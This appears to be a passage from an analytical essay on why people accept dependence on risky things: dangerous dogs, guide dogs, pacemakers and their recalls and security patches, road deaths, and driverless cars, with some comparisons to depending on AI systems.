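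It is too early to tell from these figures whether the ban has saved lives. Dog attacks had risen for years and reached 31,920 in 2024, so the ban didn't bring down the total in its first year. But that total covers every type of dog, and most attacks aren't fatal. The 12,423 hospital admissions in 2023–24 are even less informative if they cover the usual financial year, because the ownership rules were in force for only the last two months of that year.

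Critics of such bans, including the AVMA, say that any dog can bite and that prevention should focus on behaviour and responsible ownership. Supporters can point to Italy, where molossian types, such as mastiffs, were involved in 41% of fatal attacks and bull-type terriers in 28%. To tell whether these dogs are especially dangerous, we would also need to know how many of them Italians keep and how their owners treat them. Still, a government might reasonably restrict the strongest dogs even if they bite no more often than others, because their bites do more damage.

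### Depending on a guide dog

Few people depend on a pet the way someone without a bus route depends on a car, though many would be heartbroken to lose their pet. But a blind person may rely on a guide dog for every journey, and when it retires she may have to wait a long time for another. She can usually go back to a cane, but she may lose much of her speed and confidence.

A guide dog's handler knows the route and gives directions, while the dog steers around obstacles and stops at kerbs. The dog doesn't know what a traffic light means, so the handler listens to the traffic and decides when to cross. Trainers also teach the dog to refuse an order that would put the handler in danger, which they call intelligent disobedience. If the handler tells it to go forward as a quiet car approaches, the dog should stay where it is.

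This disobedience is narrow. The dog may stop her from stepping into the road, but it doesn't choose where she goes, and its refusal usually leaves her safe on the pavement. A machine could use the same design where stopping is safe. The design would be harder to copy in a system that runs a ventilator or flies an aircraft, because refusing to act there can also kill someone.

Guide dog schools breed the dogs, reject many as unsuitable, match each of the others to a person and train the two together. A blind person therefore trusts the dog partly because other people have tested it, as a pacemaker patient does with the device.

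Dogs are a weaker precedent than they seem, because neither pet owners nor guide-dog users show that people would accept depending on something that might turn on them. Pet owners accept a small risk that their dog will kill someone, but most don't depend on the dog in any practical sense. Guide-dog users do depend on their dogs, but schools have screened those dogs carefully, and the main danger is that the dog will make a mistake in traffic, not that it will attack.

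### AI systems as working animals

In *The New Breed* (2021), the robotics researcher Kate Darling argued that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. People have long used animals for work, war and company because animals have different abilities from ours, and she thought robots could also supplement people without imitating them. Some medieval courts tried pigs for killing children, whereas modern courts usually hold the owner responsible. Similarly, Darling wanted people to resist blaming robots for harm that their makers or users could have prevented.

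Wood applies the comparison with dogs to opaque AI in medicine and war. Some writers instead compare autonomous weapons to child soldiers, but he thinks children in war are too unpredictable to be a good model and that the comparison raises moral problems of its own. Others speak of centaurs, the half-human, half-horse creatures of myth, which he thinks hides the fact that a system may do things its operator never intended. A dog is trainable and often reliable, but can still act against its handler's wishes.

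In Wood's model, handlers would work with an AI system from its training onwards. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch its mistakes, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to use, and refuse to use it if civilians were at too much risk. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. Wood thinks nobody can simply buy a trained dog and expect it to obey, and that the same is true of AI. Someone who buys a finished system won't know the signs that it is about to fail.

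Wood grants that military AI systems differ from dogs. They may be networked, so one fault can spread to many machines, whereas a dog's mistake is usually limited to a particular situation. A dog can misbehave out of fear or frenzy, while an AI system may fail because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or an enemy's interference. Dogs can also be sincere with people, and Wood doubts that an AI system can be.

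Attachment creates another problem, because armies want machines that soldiers are willing to lose. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. He suggests that handlers could get to know a particular AI program, which the army would load into a vehicle just before a mission. The handlers could then sacrifice the vehicle without losing the program. But he still expects a tension between bonding with a machine and being ready to lose it.

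### Does familiarity justify trust?

Wood's case depends heavily on familiarity, which he considers more important than technical understanding of how a system works. He observes that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. This shows that familiarity produces trust, but the owners may be overconfident. Wood concedes in a footnote that familiarity may not lead directly to better predictions and that some technical knowledge is necessary. He adds that owners can still tell when something is wrong with their animals.

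USPS (2025) warned its customers that even dogs with no history of aggression can react in ways their owners don't expect.

A good record also says little about rare disasters. At the 2024 rate, the average dog has a chance of about 1.4 in a million of killing someone in a given year. Imagine a dog that is 1,000 times more dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1.4 in 1,000. The chance that it will go five years without killing anyone is

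(1 − 0.0014)⁵ ≈ 0.993

More than 99% of such dogs would therefore go five years without killing anyone. Practically every ordinary dog would too, so an owner whose dog has never killed anyone can't tell from that which kind she has.

She also has other evidence. If the dog growls whenever someone approaches its food, she can learn to keep people away at mealtimes, and she can check her guesses every day. She has good reason to trust her predictions about behaviour she sees often and in familiar conditions, but much less reason when a grandchild comes to stay for the first time. Wood similarly warns that even people who know an AI system well cannot be sure how it will behave in a new environment.

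For this reason, the most valuable part of his proposal is that handlers try to break the system, because they then create rare situations instead of waiting for them. Guide-dog schools also test their dogs before anyone depends on them, but pet owners seldom do. But handlers can only test for dangers they have thought of, and these would be harder to think of with a system more capable than they are. They would also have to start again, at least in part, after each major retraining, because the system would have changed.

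## Why do patients accept pacemakers that can fail?

Some pacemaker patients have no alternative to their device, whereas a guide-dog user who loses her dog can usually go back to a cane. A pacemaker is a small battery-powered device, usually implanted under the skin near the collarbone, with thin wires called leads that run through a vein into the heart. It monitors the heartbeat and, when the next beat is late, sends a weak electrical pulse that makes the heart contract. A defibrillator is a similar implant that can also deliver a much stronger shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm.

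Doctors call patients pacemaker-dependent if their own heartbeat is too slow or unreliable to support them without the device. If pacing stops, these patients may faint within seconds, and they can die if their hearts don't start beating fast enough on their own. Other patients need only an occasional pulse and may not notice at first that the device has failed. According to *Forensic, legal, and clinical aspects of deaths associated with implanted cardiac devices*, pacemaker malfunctions are usually not fatal but can cause symptoms such as dizziness or chest pain.

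Without a pacemaker, patients are left with an untreated heart condition, which may itself cause collapse or death. Doctors implant about 200,000 pacemakers a year in the United States. The Heart Rhythm Society puts the worldwide total for all such heart devices at 1.2 to 1.4 million a year.

### How often do the devices fail?

The most detailed count of deaths is now old. *Pacemaker and ICD generator malfunctions* (Maisel and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the annual reports that manufacturers had sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's totals.

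| United States, 1990–2002 | Pacemakers | Defibrillators |
|---|---|---|
| Devices implanted | 2,250,000 | 415,780 |
| Removed because of a confirmed malfunction | 8,834 (0.4%) | 8,489 (2.0%) |
| Deaths attributed to a malfunction | 30 | 31 |
| Deaths per device implanted | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 13,400 |

These figures are lower limits. Maisel and colleagues counted a death only if someone saw it, the malfunction led to it immediately, and the manufacturer confirmed the fault. A patient who died alone in her sleep would not be counted. The cardiologist John DiMarco noted in a commentary on other research by Maisel that when a device fails in a patient who depends on it completely, doctors may blame her heart disease for the death. Maisel and colleagues also left out faults in the leads. But even if malfunctions killed ten times as many pacemaker patients as the table shows, the risk would be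 only 1 in 7,500 per device.

In 1993, doctors removed 9.0 faulty pacemakers for every 1,000 they implanted. By 2002, they removed 1.4. The rate for defibrillators fell from 38.6 in 1993 to 7.9 in 1996, but rose to 36.4 in 2001. In MPR News' *Study tracks malfunctions of heart devices* (2006), Maisel suggested, while calling it speculation, that the rate rose because defibrillators had become smaller and more complex, with more memory and more elaborate circuits. Pacemakers were simpler and had been around for 20 years longer. If he was right, a good record with a simple device may not carry over to a more capable one, even when the same regulator oversees both.

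Patients are much more likely to have trouble with the treatment than to die of a malfunction. In *Late outcomes of congenital and childhood non-immune, isolated atrioventricular block*, a French study of children with a blocked electrical signal in the heart, nobody died during a median follow-up of 10 years, but 146 of the 286 children with pacemakers needed at least one further procedure, often just for a new battery. Long-term pacing can also weaken the heart. *Temporal Trends and Prognostic Impact of Pacemaker-Associated Heart Failure* followed 32,216 Korean patients who had no heart failure when they got their pacemakers. Within a median of 3.8 years, 12.9% developed it, though some of them might have done so without a pacemaker.

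### When replacing a faulty device is more dangerous than keeping it

An owner can take a recalled car to a garage, but a recalled heart device is inside the patient's chest, so the recall often means only a warning and closer monitoring. In 2005, FDA warnings affected more than 200,000 heart devices, according to Patient Care, and doctors had to decide whether to operate.

In an interview with Jodie Elrod, *Complication Rates Associated With ICD Generator Replacement* (2006), Andrew Krahn, a cardiologist in London, Ontario, described three patients who came to his hospital within a month in the autumn of 2005. All three had serious infections after other doctors had replaced their recalled defibrillators. One died from a complication of having the leads removed.

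*Complications associated with implantable cardioverter-defibrillator replacement in response to device advisories* (Gould and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 17 Canadian centres, which had 2,915 patients with recalled defibrillators and had replaced 533 of the devices. Over an average of less than three months after the replacement, 43 patients had complications. Of these, 31 needed another operation (5.8% of those who had a replacement), and two died after doctors removed devices because of infection. Only three of the 2,915 recalled devices were reported to have malfunctioned, and none of these malfunctions harmed the patient.

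It's tempting to conclude that doctors should have left the devices alone, but the answer depends on the patient. If we consider only the risk of death, replacing the device is safer when

chance that the device fails × chance that a failure kills > chance that the replacement kills

In the Canadian data, replacing the device killed 2 of 533 patients, or about 0.38%. A patient who would certainly die if her device failed should therefore want it replaced only if its chance of failing is above 0.38%. If only one failure in ten would kill her, the chance of failing would have to be above 3.8%. A defibrillator patient is usually closer to the second case, because a failure kills her only if she needs the device while it isn't working. The recalled devices had failed in about 0.1% of patients, below both thresholds.

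That 0.1% is probably too low for this purpose, since the devices had years of use left and more could fail later. Doctors may also have replaced the devices of the patients at greatest risk, which would have prevented some of the most dangerous failures. The 0.38% figure is based on only two deaths, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 75.

The choice also depends on who operates, so the same patient with the same device could reasonably choose differently at two hospitals. One centre reported a major complication rate of only 1.24%, according to FDAnews' *Crucial to Informed Consent* (2006). If deaths fell in the same proportion, the replacement would kill about 0.08% of patients. A patient who would certainly die without her device should then want it replaced even if its chance of failing were only 0.1%.

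Whether a recalled device was replaced seems to have depended heavily on the doctor. *Management of recalled pacemakers and implantable cardioverter-defibrillators* (2006) set out a model for comparing immediate replacement with continued monitoring, because doctors had little to guide them. Patient Care cites a European survey from the same year in which doctors replaced more than 30% of recalled devices overall, but individual doctors replaced anywhere from none to all of them. Patients' attitudes to risk can't plausibly vary that much from one doctor to the next, so these replacement rates largely reflect doctors' habits rather than patients' preferences.

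Even monitoring can be dangerous for patients who depend on their pacemakers. In an updated notice about some Boston Scientific pacemakers that were first subject to a warning in 2021, the Heart Rhythm Society says that pacing may pause during a check if the device is past its recommended replacement point. The society advises clinics to consider having the patient lie down and keeping resuscitation equipment and trained staff nearby. It agreed with the company that doctors should decide on replacement case by case.

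### The 2017 security update

In 2016, the investment firm Muddy Waters and the security company MedSec reported flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. In August 2017, the FDA said that an unauthorised person could change a pacemaker's commands (Fox Business, *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*). That could drain the battery quickly or make the device pace the heart wrongly. Abbott, which had bought St. Jude, responded with an update to the pacemakers' built-in software. The update covered six models and about 465,000 devices (Mezher, 2017, *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*).

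Patients didn't need surgery to get the update. A doctor or technician held a wand over the chest for about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. But the FDA's notice, reprinted in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears*, gave a 0.161% chance that the update would not finish and the old software would reload, a 0.023% chance that the device would lose its settings, and a 0.003% chance that it would stop working. At those rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would have led to about 750 incomplete updates, 107 losses of settings and 14 complete failures. The FDA and Abbott advised against precautionary removal of the pacemakers.

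For a dependent patient who cares only about the device stopping altogether, the update is worth having if the chance of an attack disabling her pacemaker, over the rest of its life, is greater than 3 in 100,000. The threshold should be lower, because if the update goes wrong she is in a clinic with help at hand, while an attack could happen anywhere. A man who seldom needs pacing has less to fear from a failed update or an attack. If his battery is nearly flat, he also has little time left to benefit from the update, and his next pacemaker may already have the fix. The US government's computer-emergency team, ICS-CERT, said that pacemakers made from 28 August 2017 would have it.

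Nobody knew the chance of an attack, and there were no reports that anyone had ever hurt a patient by attacking a pacemaker. But a lack of past cases is weaker evidence against future attacks than against ordinary faults, because publishing a device's weaknesses can make attacks more likely but doesn't make its battery fail more often.

*Factors Influencing the Decision to Proceed to Firmware Upgrades to Implanted Pacemakers* (Saxon et al., 2018) found that only about a quarter of 10,854 patients took the update, according to Cardiovascular Business, which also describes a Canadian study in which 3.9% of 155 patients did. Men, younger patients and those with newer implants were the most likely to take it. The last two groups probably had more years of exposure ahead of them, so their choices fit the reasoning above.

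There is less evidence on why the other patients didn't get the update. Cardiovascular Business quotes doctors who found it hard to advise patients when no attack had hurt anyone and the update carried a small risk. A heart specialist at The University of Kansas Health System thought a new pacing problem was more likely than a breach. ICS-CERT reported that Abbott urged caution with such updates. Many patients may have followed their doctors' advice, and some may never have been offered the update. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* says the quarter had the update at their next clinic visit, so the others didn't necessarily refuse it.

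The same article reports that the updates caused no pacing failures. This is reassuring, but the roughly 2,700 patients who had the update were too few to test the FDA's figure well. At a rate of 0.003%, we would expect 0.08 complete failures among them, so there would probably be none even if the true rate were several times higher. Abbott (2019) later reported that a fault after the update, at a rate of 0.0037%, had led doctors to remove some devices, though the fault did not affect the pacemakers. By then, the company was recommending the update to all eligible pacemaker patients.

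Patients could also have the wireless function turned off. Dick Cheney had this done to his defibrillator while he was US vice-president. The specialist in Kansas said a handful of his patients preferred to have their devices checked in his office, but warned that without remote monitoring, doctors might not discover a problem for months. For most people, that delay is probably a worse risk than hacking.

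### What patients rely on besides the device

Few patients could do these calculations themselves, and most of the numbers come from other people's work. Before the US Medicare programme settled its rules on paying for pacemakers in 2013, its officials reviewed 17 publications, including five randomised trials, according to the HMP Global Learning Network. The FDA decides whether a model may go on sale and can warn doctors and patients if problems appear later. European Union rules that took effect in May 2021 require closer monitoring of devices already in use. *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026) covers warnings that 20 countries issued from 2014 to 2024, including some about electrical and software faults.

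Regular check-ups probably do the most to prevent deaths from pacemaker faults. BioEd Online's *Pacemaker malfunctions totted up* reports that doctors found most of the malfunctions in Maisel's study during routine visits. A patient who depends on her pacemaker will die if its battery runs down too fast and nobody notices, but she needs only a planned operation if a technician spots the problem in time. Her safety therefore depends on attending appointments and on the clinic still having the staff to see her.

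This system has gaps. Reporting of malfunctions in the United States is mostly voluntary, and surveillance depends largely on how well manufacturers spot and report faults in their own products, according to the *2024 HRS perspective on advancing workflows for CIED remote monitoring* (2024). Protection also varies by country. The Heart Rhythm Society described a software fault in an Abbott programmer, the machine doctors use to set up certain pacemakers. American clinics already had the corrected software, but clinics in Europe and Asia expected it around January 2025 and Canadian clinics in mid-2025. Until then, Abbott advised doctors to consider backup pacing when implanting the device in a patient who depends on pacing.

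### Do patients knowingly accept the risk?

Patients rarely refuse these devices. *The Dutch Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillator Decision Aid in Clinical Practice* reports a trial of an online guide to help patients decide whether to have a defibrillator implanted or replaced. Only two patients in the trial declined one. The researchers thought that doctors' strong advice might partly explain this, and suspected that the guide had not made it clear that refusal could be medically reasonable. If patients didn't realise they could refuse, their acceptance is weak evidence that they were willing to depend on the device.

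Patients also seem fairly calm about how doctors monitor their devices. In *Cloud Follow-Up in Patients With Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices*, 97.8% of 325 patients in one region of China said they trusted a system that let doctors check and reprogram their implants remotely. 1.8% felt very uneasy about it, and 11.7% felt somewhat uneasy. But these patients were already using the system, so their answers are weak evidence about people who had stayed away from it. The questions were also about remote care, not the chance that their device would fail.

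Patients may be calm about the risk of failure partly because they know little about their implants. Cleveland Clinic's *Patients Know Less Than They Think About Their CIEDs, Survey Finds* reports that patients tested there at routine checks in 2018 knew less about their implants than they thought. Someone can still sensibly accept a pacemaker without knowing how its circuits work, as long as she is right about what would happen without it and her advisers are competent and honest. Patients do want to hear about security risks, according to *Internet of things issues related to psychiatry*.

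Some patients want to know much more about their devices. Karen Sandler, an American lawyer and free-software advocate with an implanted defibrillator, objects that she cannot inspect the software in her own body. Das, Siroky and colleagues (2020), in *Cybersecurity*, confirm that details of how these devices work are hard to get because manufacturers keep them proprietary. Researchers have had to piece them together by reading patents and taking devices apart.

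A manufacturer could answer that software is seldom the problem. *Reliability and longevity of implantable defibrillators* found that software caused only 10 of 1,537 malfunctions that compromised treatment, while batteries caused 890. But a count of malfunctions leaves out security flaws that nobody has yet exploited, and outsiders publicised the flaws in the St. Jude devices. Most patients couldn't understand the code, but they would benefit from independent experts being able to read it, much as they already benefit from trials they have never read.

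Pacemakers are good evidence that people will depend on a machine for their lives when they badly need it, it does one narrow job, and many other people keep checking it. They are much weaker evidence about machines that lack these features, including AI systems with a wide range of abilities. A patient with a failing heart also needs pacing before anyone offers her a device, whereas a bank that depends on AI will usually have created that need itself by reorganising its work around the technology. Someone with a fatal illness whose only promising treatment relies on AI is much closer to the pacemaker patient. She would have the same reason to accept a machine that might fail, provided that someone had tested it and would keep monitoring it.

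## Why are road deaths tolerated, and are driverless cars judged the same way?

Unlike pacemakers, cars kill large numbers of bystanders. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) that crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025. More than half of people killed on the roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. The motorcyclists mostly chose a dangerous way to travel, but other victims, such as children walking to school, did not.

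These figures are estimates, because many countries keep incomplete records. WHO's fact sheet, *Road traffic injuries* (2026), still gives the older figure of 1.19 million deaths a year. Another study, reported in Adhiambo's *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually* (2026), estimated 1.34 million deaths in 2023. The 21% in WHO's title is the fall in the death rate since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9%, according to iRAP's *Road deaths fall by 9% globally but stronger action is needed*.

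In the United States, 39,254 people died on the roads in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The Governors Highway Safety Association, in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), projects that drivers killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025, about 18% of the total. Cyclists made up roughly 3% of road deaths in 2023.

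With 36,640 road deaths a year in a population of 340 million, Americans face an average annual risk of about 1 in 9,300. That is slightly above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the risk that an industrial plant poses to the public. About five people a day die on British roads (Medical Xpress, 2024), or roughly 1 in 37,000 people a year. Americans live with about four times the British risk, yet neither country has given up cars, so it's hard to infer a single acceptable level of risk from these figures.

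### How did people come to tolerate cars?

Many Americans did not tolerate road deaths at first. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how city people in the 1920s blamed cars and their drivers for killing pedestrians, many of them children. Cities held safety parades in memory of the dead, and Baltimore put up a monument to the children cars had killed. By custom, people could walk anywhere in the street, and children played there, so fast cars seemed like intruders.

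In 1923, more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law requiring car owners to fit a device that limited their cars to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it. Norton argues that the petition frightened the industry into organising. If people blamed speed for road deaths, they would want slower cars, which would be much harder to sell.

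The industry and the clubs therefore worked to move the blame to pedestrians. They popularised the word "jaywalker", from "jay", an insult for a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell people off for crossing in the wrong place. A trade association offered newspapers free articles written from the basic facts of a crash, and usually blamed the pedestrian. Motoring clubs paid for safety lessons that taught children to keep out of the road. Loader, reviewing later research on cars and cities, describes the result as cars taking over the street and pushing other users aside or forcing them out.

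Propaganda can't be the whole explanation. The number of cars in the United States nearly tripled during the 1920s, and every new owner had a reason to want fast, clear roads. Some people who had feared cars as pedestrians presumably changed their minds once they could afford one. The public that accepted cars therefore included more car owners than the public that had objected to them.

Governments also made driving safer and made it easier for victims to get compensation. Massachusetts required drivers to carry liability insurance from 1927. Britain did the same in 1930 and introduced a compulsory driving test in 1935. The US Congress did not require national safety standards for vehicles until 1966, during the uproar over Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, and in 1984 states began requiring people to wear them.

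American roads had about 5.5 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1966. By 2025, the rate had fallen to 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), making a mile of driving a fifth as deadly. But Americans now drive much more, so the number of deaths has fallen by less than a third, from about 51,000. The decline has not been steady. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States was one of six countries where deaths of pedestrians and vehicle occupants rose between 1990 and 2023, although road deaths fell again in 2024 and 2025.

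Some of the trial and error that Starr described happened with cars, since each round of deaths and protest led to new rules. But the people who wanted slower cars lost an early fight to a better-funded opponent, and towns then grew up around cars. Once shops and jobs had moved to places that people could reach only by car, even someone who had signed the Cincinnati petition would probably have needed one. Because of this lock-in, today's acceptance of cars is weaker evidence of what people would have chosen at the start.

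### Do people judge driving by a different standard?

Some researchers think people excuse things in driving that they would condemn elsewhere. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, tested this with five statements about driving and five matching statements that changed only a word or two to make them about another subject. In October 2016, the polling company YouGov randomly assigned 2,157 British adults to see either the driving version (1,053 people) or the matching version (1,104 people).

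*Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity* (Goddard, 2024) repeated the experiment with 403 Americans recruited online. The table shows results for three of the five pairs. The British figures on theft come from UWE Bristol's own account.

| Response | UK, driving | UK, other version | US, driving | US, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that risk is a natural part of driving (or working), so anyone who does it has to accept that they could be seriously injured | 61% | 31% | 75% | 34% |
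| Agreed that people shouldn't drive (or smoke) in crowded areas where others have to breathe the fumes | 17% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| Rejected the claim that a car (or belongings) stolen from the street is the owner's own fault and no job for the police | 87% | 37% | 95% | 54% |

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the British results, because non-drivers answered most of the questions much as drivers did. They differed somewhat over fumes, with 31% of non-drivers and 18% of drivers agreeing that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas. The exception among the five pairs of statements concerned bending safety rules for profit, which few people would excuse in either a delivery driver or a chef, so the public does not excuse everything drivers do.

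Walker and his colleagues call it "objectively, nonsensical" to judge toxic fumes differently depending on where they come from. That seems too strong. A ban on driving in crowded areas would stop many people from getting to work or hospital, whereas a smoker can usually step away. People can also bring a suitcase indoors but often have nowhere to keep a car except the street. Those who take these differences into account are not necessarily biased. In *Systemic motonormativity*, Sliacan and Cibik (2025) object more generally that calling the pattern a bias assumes an unbiased moral standard to measure it against. They would rather study how the transport system itself puts drivers first.

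The answers about risk are also less damning than they look. Accidents at work, excluding road crashes, kill somewhat more than 100 workers a year in Britain, while road crashes kill more than 1,700 people, so someone who thinks risk is a more natural part of driving than of working may be right about the danger. The statement also concerns only injuries to drivers, so a person can agree that drivers have to accept that risk and still think it outrageous that a driver might kill a child on the pavement.

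A later study tested more comparisons and got mixed results. In *Why do cars get a free ride?* (2025), Walker and te Brömmelstroet asked 2,035 people in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands to rate both versions of each statement on a seven-point scale. The gap between smoking and driving was again large, at 2.15 points. But people were slightly less inclined to say that nothing can be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease. They were also less willing to make non-drivers subsidise drivers than to make non-cyclists subsidise cyclists.

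The five comparisons were only weakly related to one another, so they may not measure one general attitude to cars. But the combined score was lower in the Netherlands, where more people cycle and the streets are built for it. Participants also thought they were unusual in supporting travel without a car. Among the Americans, 66% believed they supported it more strongly than other people in their area did, and 8% believed the opposite. The samples were not representative, but most people can't be more supportive than most of their neighbours. If people keep quiet because they think everyone else is content with the roads, public silence about road deaths makes tolerance look stronger than it is.

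### How much safer would a driverless car have to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether particular levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some participants judged the risk from driverless cars, and the others judged the risk from cars with human drivers. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of the two groups accepted. By this measure, driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. For half of the participants to find the risk from driverless cars broadly acceptable, it had to be about 100 times lower than the existing risk from traffic.

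Liu and his colleagues asked about both ordinary and driverless cars, so their study is better evidence of a double standard than a survey that asks only about driverless cars. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that people want ordinary cars to be several times safer too, so a person who demands a much safer driverless car may want the same of every car.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons in three studies with 4,566 participants. One was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer's judgement even when it does better than a person's. The other was that most people think they drive better than average. A woman who believes her risk of causing a crash is half the average would expect a car with a risk 30% below average to make bad drivers safer but her less safe. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change, and suggested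 that advocates of driverless cars may have been wrong to emphasise safety so much.

Some of these drivers will be right about themselves. Suppose ten drivers cause ten crashes. One drives drunk and causes 5.5, and the other nine cause 0.5 each. The average is one crash per driver, so nine of the ten are twice as safe as the average. If all ten switch to a machine that causes 0.7 crashes per car, the total falls from ten to seven, because the machine replaces the drunk driver too. But if only the nine careful drivers switch, the crashes they cause rise from 4.5 to 6.3, and the drunk driver is still on the road. A machine that is somewhat safer than average could therefore reduce a city's crashes if everyone used it, but make most of its first buyers more likely to cause one.

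### What is the record so far?

Both studies came out before driverless taxis (robotaxis) were widely available. People can now hail one in more than a dozen American cities, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has grown fastest. By its own count, its weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in spring 2024 to 250,000 in spring 2025 and more than 400,000 in early 2026.

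In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance as the company's cars, on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. An 85% reduction means one crash where human drivers would have had almost seven, which would already exceed the four to five times that Liu and his colleagues found. But the 85% figure is based on only a handful of serious crashes, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

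Waymo's assessment of its own cars may be biased, but outsiders can check part of it because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The comparison with people is harder to check, since human drivers don't report every minor crash and don't all drive on the same streets at the same times. In 2024, the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead, covering 25.3 million miles. It found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries with Waymo than with human drivers. Waymo still did far better when the comparison included only recent models of ordinary cars. Waymo employees co-wrote the study, so it was not fully independent.

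Neither study could say much about deaths. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have

56.7 million miles × 1.10 ÷ 100 million miles ≈ 0.6 deaths

over the distance in the Kusano study. With an expected total below one, a clean record proves very little. If a fleet were exactly as deadly as the national average, its chance of driving *m* miles without a death would be about e^(−*rm*), where *r* is the death rate per mile. That chance drops below 5% only when

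*m* > ln(20) ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 272 million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reached almost the same figure, 275 million miles, using the death rate of the time. A fleet that has any deaths needs to drive even further. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The national rate for human drivers includes crashes like this, in which a car's own driver did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo too.

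### How one crash ended Cruise's service

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in it, and fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, misclassified the crash as a side collision, and then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

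When Cruise spoke to officials the next day, it emphasised the human driver who had caused the crash and did not make clear that its own car had dragged her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. General Motors and Cruise hired a law firm to investigate. The firm later found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video when staff tried to play it in meetings, and that staff had not pointed out the dragging themselves.

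Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise might well have kept its permits, perhaps with restrictions, if it had told officials about the dragging at once, so the case is weak evidence that the public won't forgive a machine for one mistake. A human driver started the crash, and the woman survived. Officials couldn't test the cars' software themselves and depended on the company for information. Once they thought Cruise had misled them, they had less reason to believe anything else it told them about its cars.

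Waymo has had its own incidents since and has kept operating. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it had contacted NHTSA the same day, and that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact. NHTSA opened an investigation. It was already investigating reports that Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had said that its buses were still recording violations after a software update, and Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to fix the problem with another update.

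Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, as with the school buses, but an update can then correct it in all of them. They can also fail at the same time, which nobody expects of a city's human drivers. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent the company's staff so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked the streets while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service.

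### Does the stricter standard fade with use?

People may always demand more of machines than of human drivers. Or they may be wary of anything unfamiliar and relax once they have ridden in a few driverless cars, as passengers stopped worrying about lifts without an attendant.

Fear of self-driving cars has not declined steadily in the longest series of surveys. AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in one. Automotive Fleet reported the first result, and Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says* reported the next two. Fear rose sharply in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) gives the latest two results.

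| Survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

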